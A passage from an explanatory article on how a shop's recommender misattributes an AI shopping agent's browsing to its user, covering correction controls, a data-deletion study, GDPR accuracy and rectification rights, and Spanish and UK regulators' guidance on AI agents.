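A useful "not me" button would apply to the whole errand. One press would change the actor field for all forty views, recalculate Ruth's profile and remove her from audience lists. The shop could also use these corrections to test its agent detector, though some people would press the button to hide purchases they had made themselves.

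Deleting data doesn't always stop unwanted recommendations. In the study of generative recommenders, Lubitzsch and colleagues simulated people who asked a shop to forget their interactions with hair-loss products. Such a product appeared in their top ten recommendations 14.9% of the time before deletion and 16.2% after complete retraining without those interactions. Only 12 to 14 people made requests in each run, so the increase may be chance, but there was no sign of the reduction they wanted. The model could still infer an interest from the rest of their history. Ruth would therefore need a separate control to stop recommendations for camping gear.

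### What data-protection law requires

Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay, whether or not anyone complains. If Ruth lived in the EU, the shop would have to correct its record of who made the forty views once it found the fault. Article 16 would also give her the right to demand a correction, and the shop would normally have a month to respond.

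Under guidelines that EU regulators adopted in 2017, the rights to correction and erasure cover the conclusions in a person's profile as well as the data behind them. A stored statement that Ruth is "interested in camping" is therefore hard to defend if she isn't. A score of 0.985 is more debatable, because the shop could argue that it accurately records a calculation's output. That argument would be weak here, since the calculation relied on a false label.

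Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, applied these principles to agents in February 2026. Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, describes the AEPD as the first European regulator to publish such detailed guidance. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* lists inferring false personal data as a possible failure of the accuracy principle. It also calls for organizations to design agents' memories and logs so that people can exercise their rights to access, correct and erase data. The guidance is mainly for organizations that use agents in their own work, so it fits the provider of Ruth's assistant better than it fits a shop her agent visits.

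British guidance is at an earlier stage. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, published a report on agents in January 2026. The law firm Wiggin says the report warns of agents "rapidly inferring and creating new personal information at scale". Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* adds that agents may unexpectedly infer sensitive data, which has stricter legal protection. For example, a shop might conclude that Ruth is ill because her agent ordered medicine for her father. The ICO's *Next steps* describes the report as early thinking and says not to treat it as guidance. In May, the ICO (2026) promised guidance on agents in 2026/27.

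The law is less clear on whether the shop must also repair its model. The GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased but doesn't mention model weights, although the unlearning papers present it as requiring companies to remove deleted data from trained models. Any duty to repair the model therefore depends on whether its weights contain personal data. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, advised authorities to decide that case by case. The AEPD leaves the training of language models out of its guidance. If the weights of the shop's recommender don't contain Ruth's personal data, the shop would have to correct her profile but might have no legal duty to retrain the model, and Tom could keep seeing desk lamps.
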